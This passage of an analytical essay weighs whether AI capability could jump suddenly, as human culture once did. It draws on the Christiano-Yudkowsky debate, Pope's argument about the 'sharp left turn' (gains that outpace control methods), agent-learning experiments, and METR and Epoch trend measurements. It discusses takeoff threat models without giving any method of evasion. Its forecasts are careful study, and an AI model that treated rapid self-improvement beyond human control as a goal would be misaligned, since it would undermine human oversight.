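Christiano's reply also works only if developers notice the simple changes that natural selection missed. Ngo puts the chance that they will continually pursue every simple but powerful improvement at only 30 percent. For example, AI researchers largely dismissed neural networks, the approach behind today's systems, after Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert's book *Perceptrons* appeared in 1969.

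Ngo thinks overlooked ideas matter more in AI than in most technologies. Computing power keeps growing while an idea goes unnoticed, which could make the eventual jump larger. Suppose an AI's performance grows with the square root of its computing power until someone finds a method that makes the two grow in proportion. If they find it when computing power is 100, performance jumps from 10 to 100. If they find it at 10,000, performance jumps from 100 to 10,000. Ngo notes that overlooked ideas could instead matter less in AI, if extra computing power can substitute for them.

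Developers also only partly understand what happens inside neural networks, because an automatic training process sets most of the details. They may be unable to train for exactly the abilities they want, and might instead train systems on tasks that are easy to score and hope the skills carry over to other work. An important ability could then appear as a side effect, as culture did in hominins.

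Ngo also gave a 50 percent chance that simple changes would have made chimpanzees or other animals much better at culture. A commenter pointed out that if Christiano's reply depends on both this claim and the 30 percent claim, and the two are independent, it has only a 15 percent chance of working. The commenter asked why Ngo had then moved only slightly towards expecting a very fast takeoff. Ngo answered that each further level of detail leaves out more relevant considerations and makes it less certain that the debate is still about the right thing. That seems a sensible reason not to trust a figure produced by multiplying rough guesses.

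Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, thought Ngo had misread Christiano. In Shah's view, the issue is what a process selects for, not how competently it selects. Even if developers were as short-sighted as natural selection, AI systems would become more useful fairly continuously as long as developers kept choosing the more useful ones.

Shah gave the example of a physicist who takes up abstract algebra to understand general relativity. Their background lets them learn it much faster than a beginner would. This looks like a sudden jump on a graph of their ability in algebra, but not on a graph of their ability in physics, which is what they were trying to improve. To change Shah's mind, Ngo would have to show that developers are not selecting for intelligence.

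Ngo replied that culture eventually helped hominins survive and reproduce, so natural selection could equally be described as optimizing for the right goal, but badly. Developers might do the same if they spent a long time looking for improvements in the wrong place. Shah accepted that this description was not wrong but thought it useless for prediction, because people plan ahead far better than evolution does.

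Shah is probably right about what Christiano meant. But one of Ngo's concerns meets Shah's standard, because developers who train systems on easily scored tasks are not selecting directly for usefulness. Releasing a product partly corrects this, since customers notice when a system that scores well on tests doesn't help them at work. An ability that developers never test and customers never ask for could still improve suddenly.

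### The 2021 debate

In their 2021 debate, Yudkowsky argued that what natural selection favoured matters less than Christiano thinks. The brains that helped hominins chip handaxes, make water pouches and outwit one another could later design nuclear power plants, a problem no ancestor had faced. Yudkowsky infers that a fairly small number of genetic changes to an ape brain opened up many fields at once, so changes with such broad effects must be possible, whatever selection was favouring. AI developers might come across one too.

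He granted that progress should look at least somewhat different when developers are deliberately pursuing general ability. But he complained that Christiano treats smooth progress as the default, finds a reason to set aside the one known case of general intelligence, and then returns to the default. This criticism is reasonable, because a reason to think evolution might mislead us about AI is not evidence that AI will improve smoothly.

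Yudkowsky's inference also has a problem. Hundreds of thousands of years separate the handaxe makers from the first nuclear power plant, and for most of that time people did little that would have impressed an outside observer. They may have had the general ability, but the great achievements also required knowledge that took a very long time to accumulate. An AI would not need to wait as long, since it could start from what people already know.

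Christiano expected AI to take over its own development gradually. At some point, AI would double the productivity of the whole field of AI research. The next doubling might take six months, and the one after that three. He compared this with cultural change overtaking genetic evolution, which he thought happened when culture became about as fast as evolution, not when it was already enormously faster.

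Yudkowsky asked when in prehistory that moment was supposed to be. The Acheulean is a plausible candidate, though there is no agreed way to compare the speeds of cultural and biological change. For about a million years, stone tools seem to have changed hardly any faster than the bodies of the people who made them. If so, culture did pass through a slow stage, as Christiano would expect. But this offers forecasters little reassurance, because the slow stage showed no obvious sign of what would follow.

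Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, was persuaded that the human-chimpanzee comparison deserves little weight. He also remarked that Yudkowsky kept returning to this analogy despite recommending that people reason about causes instead of analogies.

### A single case, observed from the inside

Humans are the only species known to have built an advanced technology, so nobody can check which differences from other apes mattered. Comparing living people with chimpanzees doesn't solve the problem, according to *We don’t understand what happened with culture enough*, because people kept evolving for roughly ten thousand generations after culture changed their world. Human children, for example, are unusually good at absorbing knowledge from adults. This ability may have started cumulative culture, or it may have evolved later because there was so much to learn.

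Matching the human change to a particular change in AI, such as a larger network or a better memory, is therefore a guess. *Does human evolution imply a sharp left turn from AIs?* attributes the human change mainly to culture, which let people keep knowledge that had previously died with each generation. Whether AI could make a similar gain is a separate question.

The human case is also a biased sample, because only a species that evolved enough intelligence can ask how its intelligence evolved. Even if the step from ape to human succeeded on only one planet in a billion, the people on that planet would look back and see that it had happened.

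Yudkowsky describes a way to correct for part of this bias. In his example, many lockpickers each have five hours to open five locks in order. One lock takes ten hours on average and another takes a hundred, so almost everyone fails. Among the lucky few who open all five, the hundred-hour lock takes about as long as the ten-hour one, because anyone who spent much longer on it ran out of time. You can't tell from the winners' times which lock was harder, but they opened the hard locks at fairly even intervals over the five hours.

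If the evolution of intelligence required several very unlikely steps, those steps should be spread over the history of life on Earth. The step from ape to human took too little time to be a good candidate for one of them. If there were five such steps in five billion years, the chance that any particular one would take less than seven million years is about 0.7 percent. Yudkowsky concludes that the unlikely steps, if there were any, probably came much earlier, and that evolving humans from chimpanzee-like animals was about as easy as it looks.

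This supports the argument for a jump in one respect, by making a freak accident less likely. But the lockpicker example shows only that the step was not extremely improbable. It can't show whether ability rose suddenly or smoothly during those seven million years, or whether the gain came from better brains or from the culture that followed.

Neanderthals are close to a second case. They had brains at least as large as ours and made tools in about as many steps as modern humans did before farming, yet they died out without developing advanced technology. They disappeared before any human population had taken up farming, so we can't know what they would have done with more time, but their example makes it harder to believe that a certain level of brainpower leads quickly to spaceflight.

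### What AI has done so far

Chimpanzees never did a tenth of what humans can do, but AI systems became useful well before they could match skilled people at everything. People pay for them to write code and draft documents, and AI developers use them heavily in their own research. In this respect AI has followed the path Christiano expected rather than the human-chimpanzee pattern.

Christiano's more detailed forecasts were less accurate. In 2021, he thought Codex, OpenAI's new code-writing model, was still almost useless but would improve steadily. He suggested that its value might quickly reach something below $10 million a year and then double annually. Five doublings from $10 million would give $320 million. AI coding tools now earn billions a year, so he was right that their value would grow but greatly underestimated how much.

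Yudkowsky said he would have no right to be very surprised if this technology stagnated for five years, or if it leapt forward within two years and programmers everywhere adopted it. He also thought it would be only mildly surprising if AI had large economic effects without being truly general. Useful but limited AI is therefore only modest evidence for Christiano's view. If this outcome was 90 percent likely under Christiano's view and 50 percent likely under Yudkowsky's, someone who initially thought the two views equally likely should now give Christiano's a probability of about 64 percent.

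Commenters on *reevaluating agi ruin in 2026*, a post that re-examines Yudkowsky's 2022 list of reasons to expect catastrophe, disagree about how to score the debate. One thinks Christiano has been the better forecaster, but not by much, and points out that Christiano lost a bet with Yudkowsky over whether an AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. The loss shows that Christiano underestimated how fast AI would improve at mathematics, which is a different mistake from expecting smooth progress and getting a jump.

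Another commenter recalls finding it completely implausible that, before anything remotely comparable existed, an AI would improve itself to enormous power within days or months. They say they would have made bad predictions if they had deferred to Yudkowsky's writings as they understood them. Some people now reply that those writings described such an AI as a possibility, not a forecast. Whichever reading is right, it is hard to score a scenario afterwards if its supporters never gave it a probability.

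Christiano has become less confident of a slow takeoff. In an undated comment on *A slow takeoff might still look fast*, someone who appears to be Christiano raised their estimate of the chance of a fast takeoff from 30 percent to between 40 and 50 percent. In 2026, a commenter who had just spoken to him reported that he now put the chance of a slow takeoff at 40 percent.

This doesn't necessarily mean that he now finds the comparison with chimpanzees more convincing, because his test depends on world output, not on AI's abilities. If AI that can double output in a year is only a few years away, and businesses take time to adopt the weaker systems that come before it, there may be no time for a four-year doubling first. Someone who expects AI's abilities to improve smoothly could still predict a fast takeoff because they expect the improvement to be quick.

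The 2026 post observes that the "sharp capabilities gain" Yudkowsky warned about had not yet happened, even though AI was already doing a lot of work in AI research. A commenter was not surprised, because people still had to supervise that research and AI systems could not judge their own work over long periods. On this view, the real test will come when AI systems can carry out research largely without human help. This is coherent, but it means that steady progress until then will not count against the view.

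## Whether a change like the start of cumulative culture could recur in AI

AI developers may overlook a simple improvement, as natural selection did, but that improvement need not be nearly as large as culture was. In *Chimps, Humans, and AI*, Magnus Vinding (2020) argues that a gain of that kind cannot happen twice. Humans went from having no symbolic language and no technology that builds on itself to having both, which Vinding calls a zero-to-one difference. Similarly, once physics can predict the motion of the planets, further work can only make the predictions more accurate.

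Vinding uses chess to suggest that people are closer to the ceiling than the comparison with chimpanzees implies. On the Elo scale, which rates players by their results, an early beginner has about 300 points, the best human ever reached 2,882, and the best possible machine might reach 3,600. The gap between the beginner and the best human is more than three times the gap between the best human and the best possible machine. However, technology has no obvious equivalent to the fixed rules and best possible result in chess.

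Even if Vinding is right, a later change could be very fast. He accepts that the human leap took thousands of years, from early humans to today's. Farming and industry both raised the growth rate enormously, even though people already had language and cumulative technology. A change that builds on existing abilities can therefore make a forecast badly wrong.

### The bottleneck that culture removed

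In *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* (2023), the AI researcher Quintin Pope gives a more specific reason to expect no repeat. A "sharp left turn" is a sudden increase in an AI's abilities that outpaces the methods for controlling it.

Pope notes that an animal's brain learns throughout its life, but nearly all of that learning is lost when the animal dies, and the next generation inherits only slightly different genes. If a brain makes two small updates a second for 20 years, that is about 1.2 billion updates per generation, compared with one for evolution. Culture let humans pass some of this learning on. Even if only one part in 10,000 survived, culture would have advanced about 100,000 times as fast as biological evolution. On this account, progress sped up because humans began to keep some of what they learned, not because their brains suddenly became much better.

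AI developers waste far less learning. They put most of their computing power into one large training run in which each step builds on the last. To recreate the human case, they would have to run billions of steps of learning, delete the result, slightly adjust the design and start again. They do usually train each new model from scratch, but with far more computing power than the last one. If each model uses ten times as much as the one before, all the earlier models together used only a ninth as much as the latest, so reusing all that work would add about 11 percent to the latest model's training.

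Pope concludes that if we understand why human progress took off, and that cause is absent from AI development, the human case is no evidence of how fast AI will improve. The reasoning is valid, but it is hard to understand why human progress took off, as *We don’t understand what happened with culture enough* argues.

Many animals pass on some of what they learn, so if saving any learning at all were enough, chimpanzee technology should have accelerated too. Pope's explanation can still hold if each generation of animals inherits the same amount of know-how and adds nothing lasting to it. But then the decisive change came when inherited know-how began to grow, which is a threshold like the one in Lewis and Laland's simulations. AI systems could still be below a threshold of that kind, even if their training wastes very little.

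The cultural intelligence hypothesis separately supports Pope's conclusion. It holds that humans outperform chimpanzees mainly because they are better at learning from each other. Young children do about as well as chimpanzees on many physical puzzles, and much better when they can imitate someone. Early hominins had little worth learning from one another, but language models had a huge stock of human writing from the start, so each improvement in their ability to use it could help them. This complements Christiano's point that developers, unlike natural selection, have wanted useful systems all along. But the hypothesis is much less reassuring once AI systems start adding much of the stock of knowledge themselves, because it will no longer grow at a human pace.

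Pope thinks a fast takeoff is possible by other routes. AI systems could speed up AI research, or they could seek out new training data themselves, for example by running biology experiments. He expects either to be less abrupt than the human case, because neither would suddenly release a learning process thousands of times faster than anything before it.

### One percent of the way across, or 99

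In 2013, Yudkowsky examined the argument that if most of the human advantage came from crossing a threshold in sharing knowledge, that gain can't be repeated, and better brains or programs will bring much smaller gains. He also considered the reply that humans may be only 1 percent of the way across the threshold, rather than 99 percent. Humans can't transfer a complete skill from one mind to another, or make thousands of Einsteins who read each other's thoughts, but AI systems might do something similar.

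The first 1 percent of knowledge sharing could matter more than the other 99 percent. In Yudkowsky's example, a thousand beings who share 1 percent of their knowledge outcompete a hundred million who share nothing, but a thousand who share everything lose to a hundred million who share 1 percent.

The answer depends on what the percentage measures. Suppose each generation works out one unit of know-how and passes on a fraction f of everything it knows. The stock then settles at 1/(1 − f) units, which is 1.01 at 1 percent, 2 at 50 percent and 100 at 99 percent, so almost all the gain comes as f approaches 100 percent. In Pope's example, by contrast, growth starts once one part in 10,000 of the learning survives, and it could become up to 10,000 times faster if the rest survived too. The real speedup available must be far smaller, because others already know most of what a person learns in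 a lifetime. Still, Pope's numbers give no reason to think that humans have used up the gains from sharing.

Yudkowsky also asks why, if sharing knowledge brings a gain only once, printing seemed to bring an even larger gain than writing or speech. The point is suggestive, but about three centuries separate Europe's first printed books from the Industrial Revolution, and much else changed in between. He is "extremely skeptical that all the big thresholds are already in our past", but admits that growth records can hardly settle the matter. Looking at what holds AI back now is more useful.

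### Models that forget what they learn in use

Removing a bottleneck could raise AI's ability once, or make it grow faster from then on. Suppose ability rises by 10 points a year. A one-time gain of 30 points raises ability more at first than doubling the growth rate does, but the two are equal after three years. After ten years, ability has risen by 200 points with the doubled rate and by 130 with the one-time gain.

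The closest match to Pope's bottleneck is that most models do not learn permanently while people use them. Their weights, the numbers that store what they learned in training, stay fixed, so whatever a model works out during a task is lost unless someone saves it.

Developers can keep some of the lessons from a model's use by training the next model on records of that use. If they do so every six months, a lesson takes three months on average to reach the next model. Learning immediately would remove that delay, a one-time gain of three months. It would also raise the rate of progress if it saved lessons that would otherwise be lost permanently, or if each lesson made the next one easier to learn.

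*Continuous Learning from Executable Environments* (2026) looked for this kind of compounding. Two small models trained for three generations on skills they had acquired themselves, with no human decisions between generations. The first generation of the larger of the two passed 85 of 224 attempts at new practice tasks, compared with 9 for the original model. On a separate examination, it passed 25 of 400 attempts and the original passed none. But neither model made any clear further gain on the examination in the second or third generation. This looks like a one-time gain rather than a lasting increase in the rate of improvement, though each result comes from a single training run and larger models might do better.

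Learning from other models' output can even make a model worse. In *Who Pays for the Knowledge Models Copy?* (2026), simple language models learned from *On the Origin of Species* or *Moby-Dick*, and each later generation learned from text the previous one had produced. Over 12 generations, rare variants disappeared by chance, much as difficult skills disappear in Henrich's model. Fresh human text brought them back. Besides retaining what it learns, a model therefore needs new evidence or some way to tell which of its lessons are right.

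### Agents that hand over their work

AI systems already have one perfect means of transmission, because anyone who has a model's weights can copy them exactly. Agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks on their own, have much more difficulty passing on what they learn during those tasks, and usually have to write it in a note.

In *Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood*, Liu (2026) measured how much is lost when one agent hands over to another. Agents played 56 small text games with hidden rules. In one arrangement, a single agent played eight lives and remembered everything. In another, eight agents played one life each, and each left the next a note of at most 300 characters. The full rules of every game fitted within that limit, so the limit did not cause the loss.

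All six models learned less in the chain. For four of them, eight generations of agents got about as far as a single agent did in four lives, and the other two did worse. The table shows the average scores of OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol over the last four lives on the ten games where it lost most.

| What each new agent received | Average score out of 5 |
|---|---|
| A note based on the previous note and one life | 1.65 |
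| A note based on the full record of earlier lives | 3.47 |
| The full record itself | 4.29 |
| Nothing new, because one agent played all eight lives | 4.24 |

Most of the loss came from writing summaries of summaries. Across all the games, a correct fact in one note survived into the next 89 percent of the time, but a fact missing from one note appeared in the next only 14 percent of the time. Agents along the chain usually kept earlier conclusions but had trouble reaching new ones, because an observation that made no sense to one agent was lost before a later agent could have explained it.

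The chain learned about half as fast because of this bottleneck, so removing it would roughly double the speed of learning, far less than the 100,000-fold change in Pope's example. Developers can partly fix the bottleneck with a simple change, which is to keep the full record and let each agent consult it when writing a note. The games were small and each chain was short, so the loss could be larger in projects that take months.

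People may lose less of what they learn when they pass it on. Liu cites a 2021 experiment in which chains of eight people, each with two lives in unfamiliar video games, improved about as fast as individuals with unlimited lives. In *Language and Experience*, Colas, Mills and colleagues (2025) ran similar chains of ten artificial players that used a language model to write and interpret advice. Performance generally rose from one generation to the next, with some setbacks.

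### Do groups of agents accumulate anything?

In *The Ratchet Effect in Silico*, Zhuang (2025) built a group of small language models that came closer to cumulative culture. The models solved maths and science problems, checked one another's answers, stored those that every other model accepted, and trained on them. Over repeated rounds, each model's average score rose by 9 to 19 points.

Checking mattered most. The group averaged 54.8 percent with everything in place and 37.8 percent without the checks, which is lower than the 41.5 percent the models averaged before they started. Accurate copying made the results worse when the group copied mistakes. The improvement also depended on problems with clear answers, and a group of small models catching up with larger ones is not evidence that the best models could keep improving in the same way.

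*TerraLingua* (2026) tested a more open-ended setting. Its agents lived in a simulated world for at most 100 time steps, had to find food, could reproduce, and could leave written notes that outlasted them. In the main version, the longest chain of notes that built on earlier notes averaged 175 links. When agents could write notes but not read them, the chains were short and the notes were simpler.

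This resembles accumulation, although another language model judged which notes descended from which, and most notes contained nothing new. More importantly, populations that could not read the notes lasted longer, averaging about 2,250 time steps versus 1,670 in the main version. The agents accumulated writing without any sign that it helped them survive, whereas handaxe makers had to produce tools that cut.

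Agents can also learn conventions that they could not have invented. In *GlossoGen* (2026), by Stengel-Eskin, Sander and colleagues, one agent saw the symptoms of a sick alien and another knew the treatments, but every character they exchanged used up time. Strong models invented terse codes when they could discuss earlier rounds. Weaker models never invented a code, but they could learn an existing one by watching others use it. Stengel-Eskin and colleagues see potential for cumulative culture here, but the result is closer to the puzzle-box experiments with chimpanzees and bumblebees, in which the learners acquired a skill but did not improve it.

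Contact between agents is not enough on its own to start cumulative culture. *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* (Li, Li and Zhou, 2026) found that members of Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, hardly adapted to one another. *What Do AI Agents Talk About?* (2026) offers the explanation that the agents have no lasting memory of what they read there.

The choice of model matters too. *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (2026) describes an earlier experiment in which ten generations of agents played a game about giving to others. The most successful half of each generation survived and advised the newcomers. Cooperation rose among agents based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet but fell among those based on GPT-4o. The design could not rule out that new agents tended to drift towards certain strategies regardless of which agents had survived.

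### When sharing pays

Agents that can check their progress can search much faster by sharing it. Suppose a problem has ten steps, and an agent has a 50 percent chance of solving each in the time available. An agent working alone solves all ten about once in a thousand attempts, so the chance that at least one of ten independent agents succeeds is about 1 percent. If all ten work on each step and share the first correct solution, their chance is about 99 percent. *Scaling Discovery through Test-Time Communication* (2026) proves a general result of this kind, but only for agents that can verify each step and then search independently again. In its small test on computing tasks where agents could not run the official check, working together did not beat independent attempts.

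Other experiments found smaller benefits. In *Test-Time Compute Scales Better with Parallel Agent Teams* (2026), a team of ten agents beat the best of ten independent agents on eight of 12 tasks, by 79.0 to 69.1 on one. Teams did worse with one agent in charge. *AgentRxiv* (2025) gave groups of research agents a shared server for their reports. Agents that could read their own earlier research raised a maths score 11.4 percent above its starting point, and several groups sharing their research raised it 13.7 percent.

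Without shared records, agents repeat each other's work. When *AutoScientists* (2026) removed all sharing from a team of six agents, five independently found the same first improvement, and the team used about a third of its budget on duplicates. But in another of the paper's comparisons, the full team ended up no better than a single agent, although the team ran fewer experiments.

These gains affect the rate as long as useful steps remain to share. Developers are already trying the methods that produce them, so the gains are likely to arrive incrementally.

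### Research that people still direct

The third bottleneck is human direction of AI research. Removing it could speed up progress the most, because AI could then produce better AI without waiting for people. In *Athanor*, Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested a limited version of this. Four copies of Claude Opus 5.5 had 104 hours to turn a small raw language model into a useful assistant. People chose the goal, the tests and the length of the project, but gave no research advice.

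The agents raised the model's score from 15.9 to 67.3, slightly above the official assistant version's 66.5. The model also roughly matched that version on tests the agents did not know about. After 21 hours, every new best model combined training done by several agents, partly by averaging model weights. Human teachers cannot merge skills this way.

Progress slowed, however. The score reached about 60 after $2,400 of spending, and the last six points cost about $8,000. Zhou and colleagues think the clearest limit was a lack of different ideas. All four agents chose the same main source of training data within the first hour and tested few alternatives. The model's size was not the limit, because the same company's equally small reasoning version scored 80.5.

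Other work suggests that this is a common problem. *Can LLM Agents Discover?* (2026) found that agents in machine-learning competitions settled on an approach and began refining it sooner than people did. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026) warns that agents with the same training share blind spots, so their agreement is weak evidence that they are right. If people mainly supply variety and independent checks, removing them too early could slow progress, though progress could become much faster if AI systems learn to supply both.

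The agents worked for only about 9 percent of the 104-hour project and spent 87 percent of it waiting for training jobs and tests to finish, so faster thinking alone would not have helped much. Choosing better experiments could have saved much more time.

Pope expects a sharp upward kink around the time AI contributes more to AI research than people do, but even fast growth in AI's contribution wouldn't guarantee one. If people do a constant amount of research and AI adds an amount that doubles every year, the total grows by 9 percent a year when AI does a tenth as much as people, 50 percent when it does as much, and 91 percent when it does ten times as much. The rise from 9 to 91 percent takes almost seven years, with no jump when AI overtakes people. The change would be sharper if each improvement in AI also shortened the doubling time. The success of the *Athanor* agents doesn't show how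 strong that feedback would be, because they were improving a small model, not themselves.

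## What measured AI trends show about breaks and extrapolation

If AI has begun to speed up AI research, models should be improving faster than before. Researchers track that improvement mainly with two measures, time horizons and the Epoch Capabilities Index. Both have risen steeply for years, unlike anything in the Acheulean, but forecasters still have to decide which period's trend to extrapolate. Progress sped up in 2024, and many forecasters gave the older trend too much weight.

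### How METR measures time horizons

METR, a non-profit in Berkeley that tests AI systems, rates an AI by the length of the software tasks it can complete, measured by how long a skilled person needs, not how long the AI takes. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) describes the procedure for the current set of 228 tasks, which range from looking up a fact to training a classifier. Software engineers typically make about four attempts at each task, and METR averages the times of the successful attempts. For the 29 percent of tasks without valid timings, it used an expert's estimate. Each AI then attempts the tasks several times on its own, and a program marks the results.

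METR fits a curve to each AI's results:

log(odds of success) = a − b × log₂(t)

Here t is the time a person needs, a is higher for more capable AIs, and b determines how quickly the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. The 50 percent time horizon is the value of t at which success and failure are equally likely. If b is 0.4, each doubling of a task's length cuts the odds of success by about a third, and the AI's 80 percent horizon is only about an eleventh of its 50 percent horizon. METR's February 2026 figures for Claude Opus 4.6 show a gap of about that size, with 12 hours at 50 percent and 1 hour 10 minutes at 80 percent. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* describes the 80 percent figure as more useful for deciding how much work to hand over to an AI without review.

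METR's original 2025 report found that the 50 percent horizon had doubled every seven months since 2019, or about 3.3-fold growth a year. *METR Time Horizons* describes a later update that found a doubling time of about three and a half months for recent models, or roughly tenfold growth a year. GPT-4's horizon was four minutes in 2023.

METR's plot ends with Claude Mythos in May 2026, according to Nguyen and Fithian, so this series has no measurements for late 2026. In January 2026 METR raised the number of tasks that take people eight hours or more from 14 to 31. The longest take about 30 hours, and Nguyen and Fithian think adding much longer ones would be difficult.

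### Does every doubling mean the same thing?

METR fits its curve on the assumption that tasks get harder for AI by the same amount each time their length doubles. In October 2026, Nguyen and Fithian tested this by allowing that amount to vary with task length. They found that tasks taking people between two and 30 minutes are all about equally hard for AI. Going from a three-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. Their curves predicted results on held-out tasks better than a straight-line version did on all 12 scores they used.

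An AI whose ability rose steadily would pass quickly through the flat stretch, so its horizon could seem to accelerate even though its ability had not. Several GPT-4-era models had horizons in that range, so the 2024 speed-up may have been an illusion.

It probably wasn't. Nguyen and Fithian also estimated each AI's general ability on the tasks without converting it into human time, and these estimates, once rescaled, were almost identical to METR's published horizons. The plot therefore seems to record ability well, even where "minutes" is a misleading name for the units. Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute that the horizons have grown exponentially, and their estimates for the strongest AIs hardly differ from the straight-line ones.

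The problem could return with longer tasks. If month-long projects are barely harder for AI than week-long ones, horizons will jump from weeks to months without unusual progress. If they are much harder, horizons will stall while AI keeps improving.

### How the Epoch Capabilities Index combines benchmarks

Most benchmarks are useful for only a few years, because early models fail nearly every question and later ones answer nearly all of them correctly. The research institute Epoch AI deals with this by placing models and benchmarks on one scale. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, explain the method, which uses the equation

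score = σ(slope × (capability − difficulty))

where σ is an S-shaped function that runs from 0 to 1. A model scores 50 percent on a benchmark whose difficulty equals the model's capability. The researchers fitted the equation to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. The models didn't all have to take the same tests, as long as enough of the tests overlapped.

On their scale, the capability of the best models rose by about 0.55 a year, roughly the difference between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5. On a benchmark with a slope of 4, this gain would raise the score from 10 percent to 50 percent in the first year, to 90 percent in the second and to 99 percent in the third. Someone who watched only this benchmark would see a breakthrough followed by a plateau, although the models had improved at the same rate throughout.

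The fit uses no release dates, so the method doesn't force capability to rise in a straight line. Its capability estimates also agree fairly well with METR's measure. Ho and colleagues found that a model's capability accounts for 85 percent of the variation in the logarithm of its time horizon. A steady rise of 0.55 a year corresponds to a horizon that doubles every four to five months.

The index uses the same method but rescales the numbers, and Epoch AI keeps updating its data. On the original scale, GPT-4 (March 2023) rates 1.60 and GPT-5 (August 2025) rates 2.65. When Ho and colleagues simply extended the trend, it reached about 4.4 in October 2028.

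A new model would have to gain about 5.5 units on this scale at once to pass AI Impacts' ten-year threshold for a large discontinuity, more than five times the gap between GPT-4 and GPT-5. A technology that improves this quickly could transform the economy without ever passing that threshold.

### Rival ways to extend the curve

The simplest way to forecast is to hold the doubling time constant. METR did this in 2025, using a doubling time of seven months, and predicted that within five years AI would be able to automate many software tasks that take people a month.

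In *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (February 2026), Ge, Bastani and Bastani argued that the same data fit an S-curve that flattens. Their curve, fitted to 15 leading models released up to November 2025, passed its inflection point in June 2025, and an S-curve of this kind is halfway to its ceiling at its inflection point. METR had estimated that the leading models of mid-2025 had horizons of one and a half to two hours, so the ceiling would be three to four hours. Claude Opus 4.6, released the same month as the paper, had a horizon of 12 hours.

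The curve fitted the past well partly because Ge and colleagues minimised squared errors in minutes rather than in percentages. Missing a 160-minute horizon by 20 percent then counts 64 times as much as missing a four-minute horizon by a factor of two, so the last few models largely determine the curve's shape. Ge and colleagues wanted to show how fragile forecasts of exponential growth are, not to offer a firm forecast of their own. They partly succeeded, since a reasonable-looking choice of method changed the forecast from rapid growth to a plateau.

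Their more interesting model multiplies two S-curves, one for the basic language model and one for its training in step-by-step reasoning. In the fitted version, the reasoning curve passes its inflection point in June 2026. If capability were the product of four technologies, each improving by 50 percent a year until it levelled off, it would grow about fivefold a year at first, 3.4-fold once one technology had levelled off, and 2.25-fold after two had. Growth stays exponential only if new technologies arrive as fast as old ones level off. This is plausible, and it resembles the wait for lucky leaps in the model by Kolodny and colleagues, but a forecaster can't use it to tell whether the next technology is coming.

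Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, tied the forecast to computing power. In their model, the time horizon depends on training compute multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms, and researchers improve the algorithms by running experiments, which also need compute. Further improvements may get harder to find, so the efficiency of the algorithms eventually grows at a fixed multiple of the rate at which experimental compute grows. If both kinds of compute grow together, then

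growth rate of time horizon = c × growth rate of compute

where c is a constant estimated from past data. Halving the growth rate of compute would thus turn a seven-month doubling time into a 14-month one. OpenAI's own projections at the time had its compute growing more slowly from about 2028. With that slowdown, the 50 percent horizon reaches one month in 2033 instead of 2029, and the 80 percent horizon reaches it seven years later than the simple trend implies.

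Whitfill and colleagues assume that compute limits research and that labour, whether human or AI, does not. This assumption rules out the feedback in which AI researchers speed up AI progress. It may have been harmless for 2018 to 2025, when people did nearly all the research, but extending it beyond that period is just the kind of extrapolation to which the Lucas critique applies.

Ajeya Cotra of METR estimates how much more labour AI would have to supply to double the overall rate of AI progress while compute keeps growing as before (*AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, 2026). Suppose that better software and more compute had each contributed one unit of progress a year. To raise the total from two units to four, software has to contribute three, so it must improve three times as fast. If labour and experiments matter equally in finding better software, tripling its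 pace with the same experiments takes nine times the labour. Allowing for uncertainty, and for good ideas becoming harder to find, Cotra puts the required increase in labour at roughly tenfold. Anthropic staff informally report an increase of about twelvefold, though people often misjudge how much a tool speeds them up.

Cotra infers from this arithmetic that AI must already be extremely useful to researchers, and that if the gains compound, a naive extrapolation reaches superintelligence within a year. But the same arithmetic implies that a ninefold increase in labour only doubles progress, so the next doubling would need far more help from AI than the last one.

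The table extends Claude Opus 4.6's 12-hour horizon along four illustrative paths. None of them is a forecast by anyone named above, and METR has no tasks long enough to check them.

| Path from February 2026 | 50% horizon of one working month (167 hours) | 50% horizon of one working year (2,000 hours) |
|---|---|---|
| Doubles every 14 months | Mid-2030 | Late 2034 |
| Doubles every 7 months | Spring 2028 | Mid-2030 |
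| Doubles every 3.5 months | March 2027 | Spring 2028 |
| Doubles in 3.5 months, then each doubling takes 10 percent less time | January 2027 | Autumn 2027 |

An accelerating path is hard to tell from a steady one for the first year or so. Choosing between the old doubling time and the new one affects a forecast much more than assuming acceleration does, at least until horizons reach months.

### How long a break takes to show

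If the doubling time suddenly falls from seven months to three and a half, then after t months the new path is 2^(t/7) times as high as the old one would have been.

| Months since the change | Growth on the old path | Growth on the new path | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.3-fold | 1.8-fold | 1.3-fold |
| 7 | 2-fold | 4-fold | 2-fold |
| 14 | 4-fold | 16-fold | 4-fold |
| 21 | 8-fold | 64-fold | 8-fold |

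METR's error bars are wider than the early gaps between the old trend and the faster path. It estimated the horizon of Claude Opus 4.5, from November 2025, at 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95 percent interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. The estimate is about 2.7 times the lower bound, and the upper bound is about 4.2 times the estimate. With errors of that size, a single model on the faster path would not be clearly above the old trend until about ten months after the change. The change should be detectable sooner with several models, because some errors, such as an unlucky choice of tasks, shift all the estimates in the same direction and so affect the slope less.

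Ho and colleagues tested how quickly their method could detect a break by simulating models whose capability suddenly began to rise twice as fast. The method usually detected the change within two to three months if all models sped up and the data were moderately noisy. Noise affected detection time more than anything else they varied. Raising the noise eightfold made detection take about four times as long, while a larger acceleration hardly shortened it.

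The method also found an acceleration in 38 percent of the simulations that had none. Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 20 percent chance that progress has doubled in speed, and the method always detects such a doubling. If the method finds an acceleration, that chance rises only to about 40 percent. Ho and colleagues sensibly recommend treating such a finding as a reason to look for other evidence.

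On real data, the method put a break in April 2024, when the annual gain rose from 0.35 to 0.69. This 1.95-fold increase was just below the method's twofold threshold for counting an acceleration as detected. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* later found a clear acceleration in several measures around when the first reasoning models appeared in 2024, though it warns that progress may not have sped up as much on tasks whose answers are hard to check.

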